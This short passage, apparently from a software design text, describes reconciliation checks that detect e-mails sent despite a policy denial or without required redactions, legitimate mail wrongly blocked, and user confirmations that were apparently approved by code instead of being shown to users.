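The first loop finds messages that were sent unchecked, despite a denial, or without the required redactions. The second finds legitimate e-mails that overcautious code has blocked. For this to work, the policy service has to record a fingerprint of each message it checks and of any redacted version. The alarm comes after the first bad e-mail has been sent, but it can prevent later ones. The mail server can also stop the first one if it makes the same comparison before sending.

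Confirmations need a separate check that compares the policy service's requests with the dialogs users saw. An approval that arrives five milliseconds after the request almost certainly came from code. Totals can also reveal a problem without matching individual messages. For example, something is wrong if the policy service requested 900 confirmations last week and the application displayed no dialogs.
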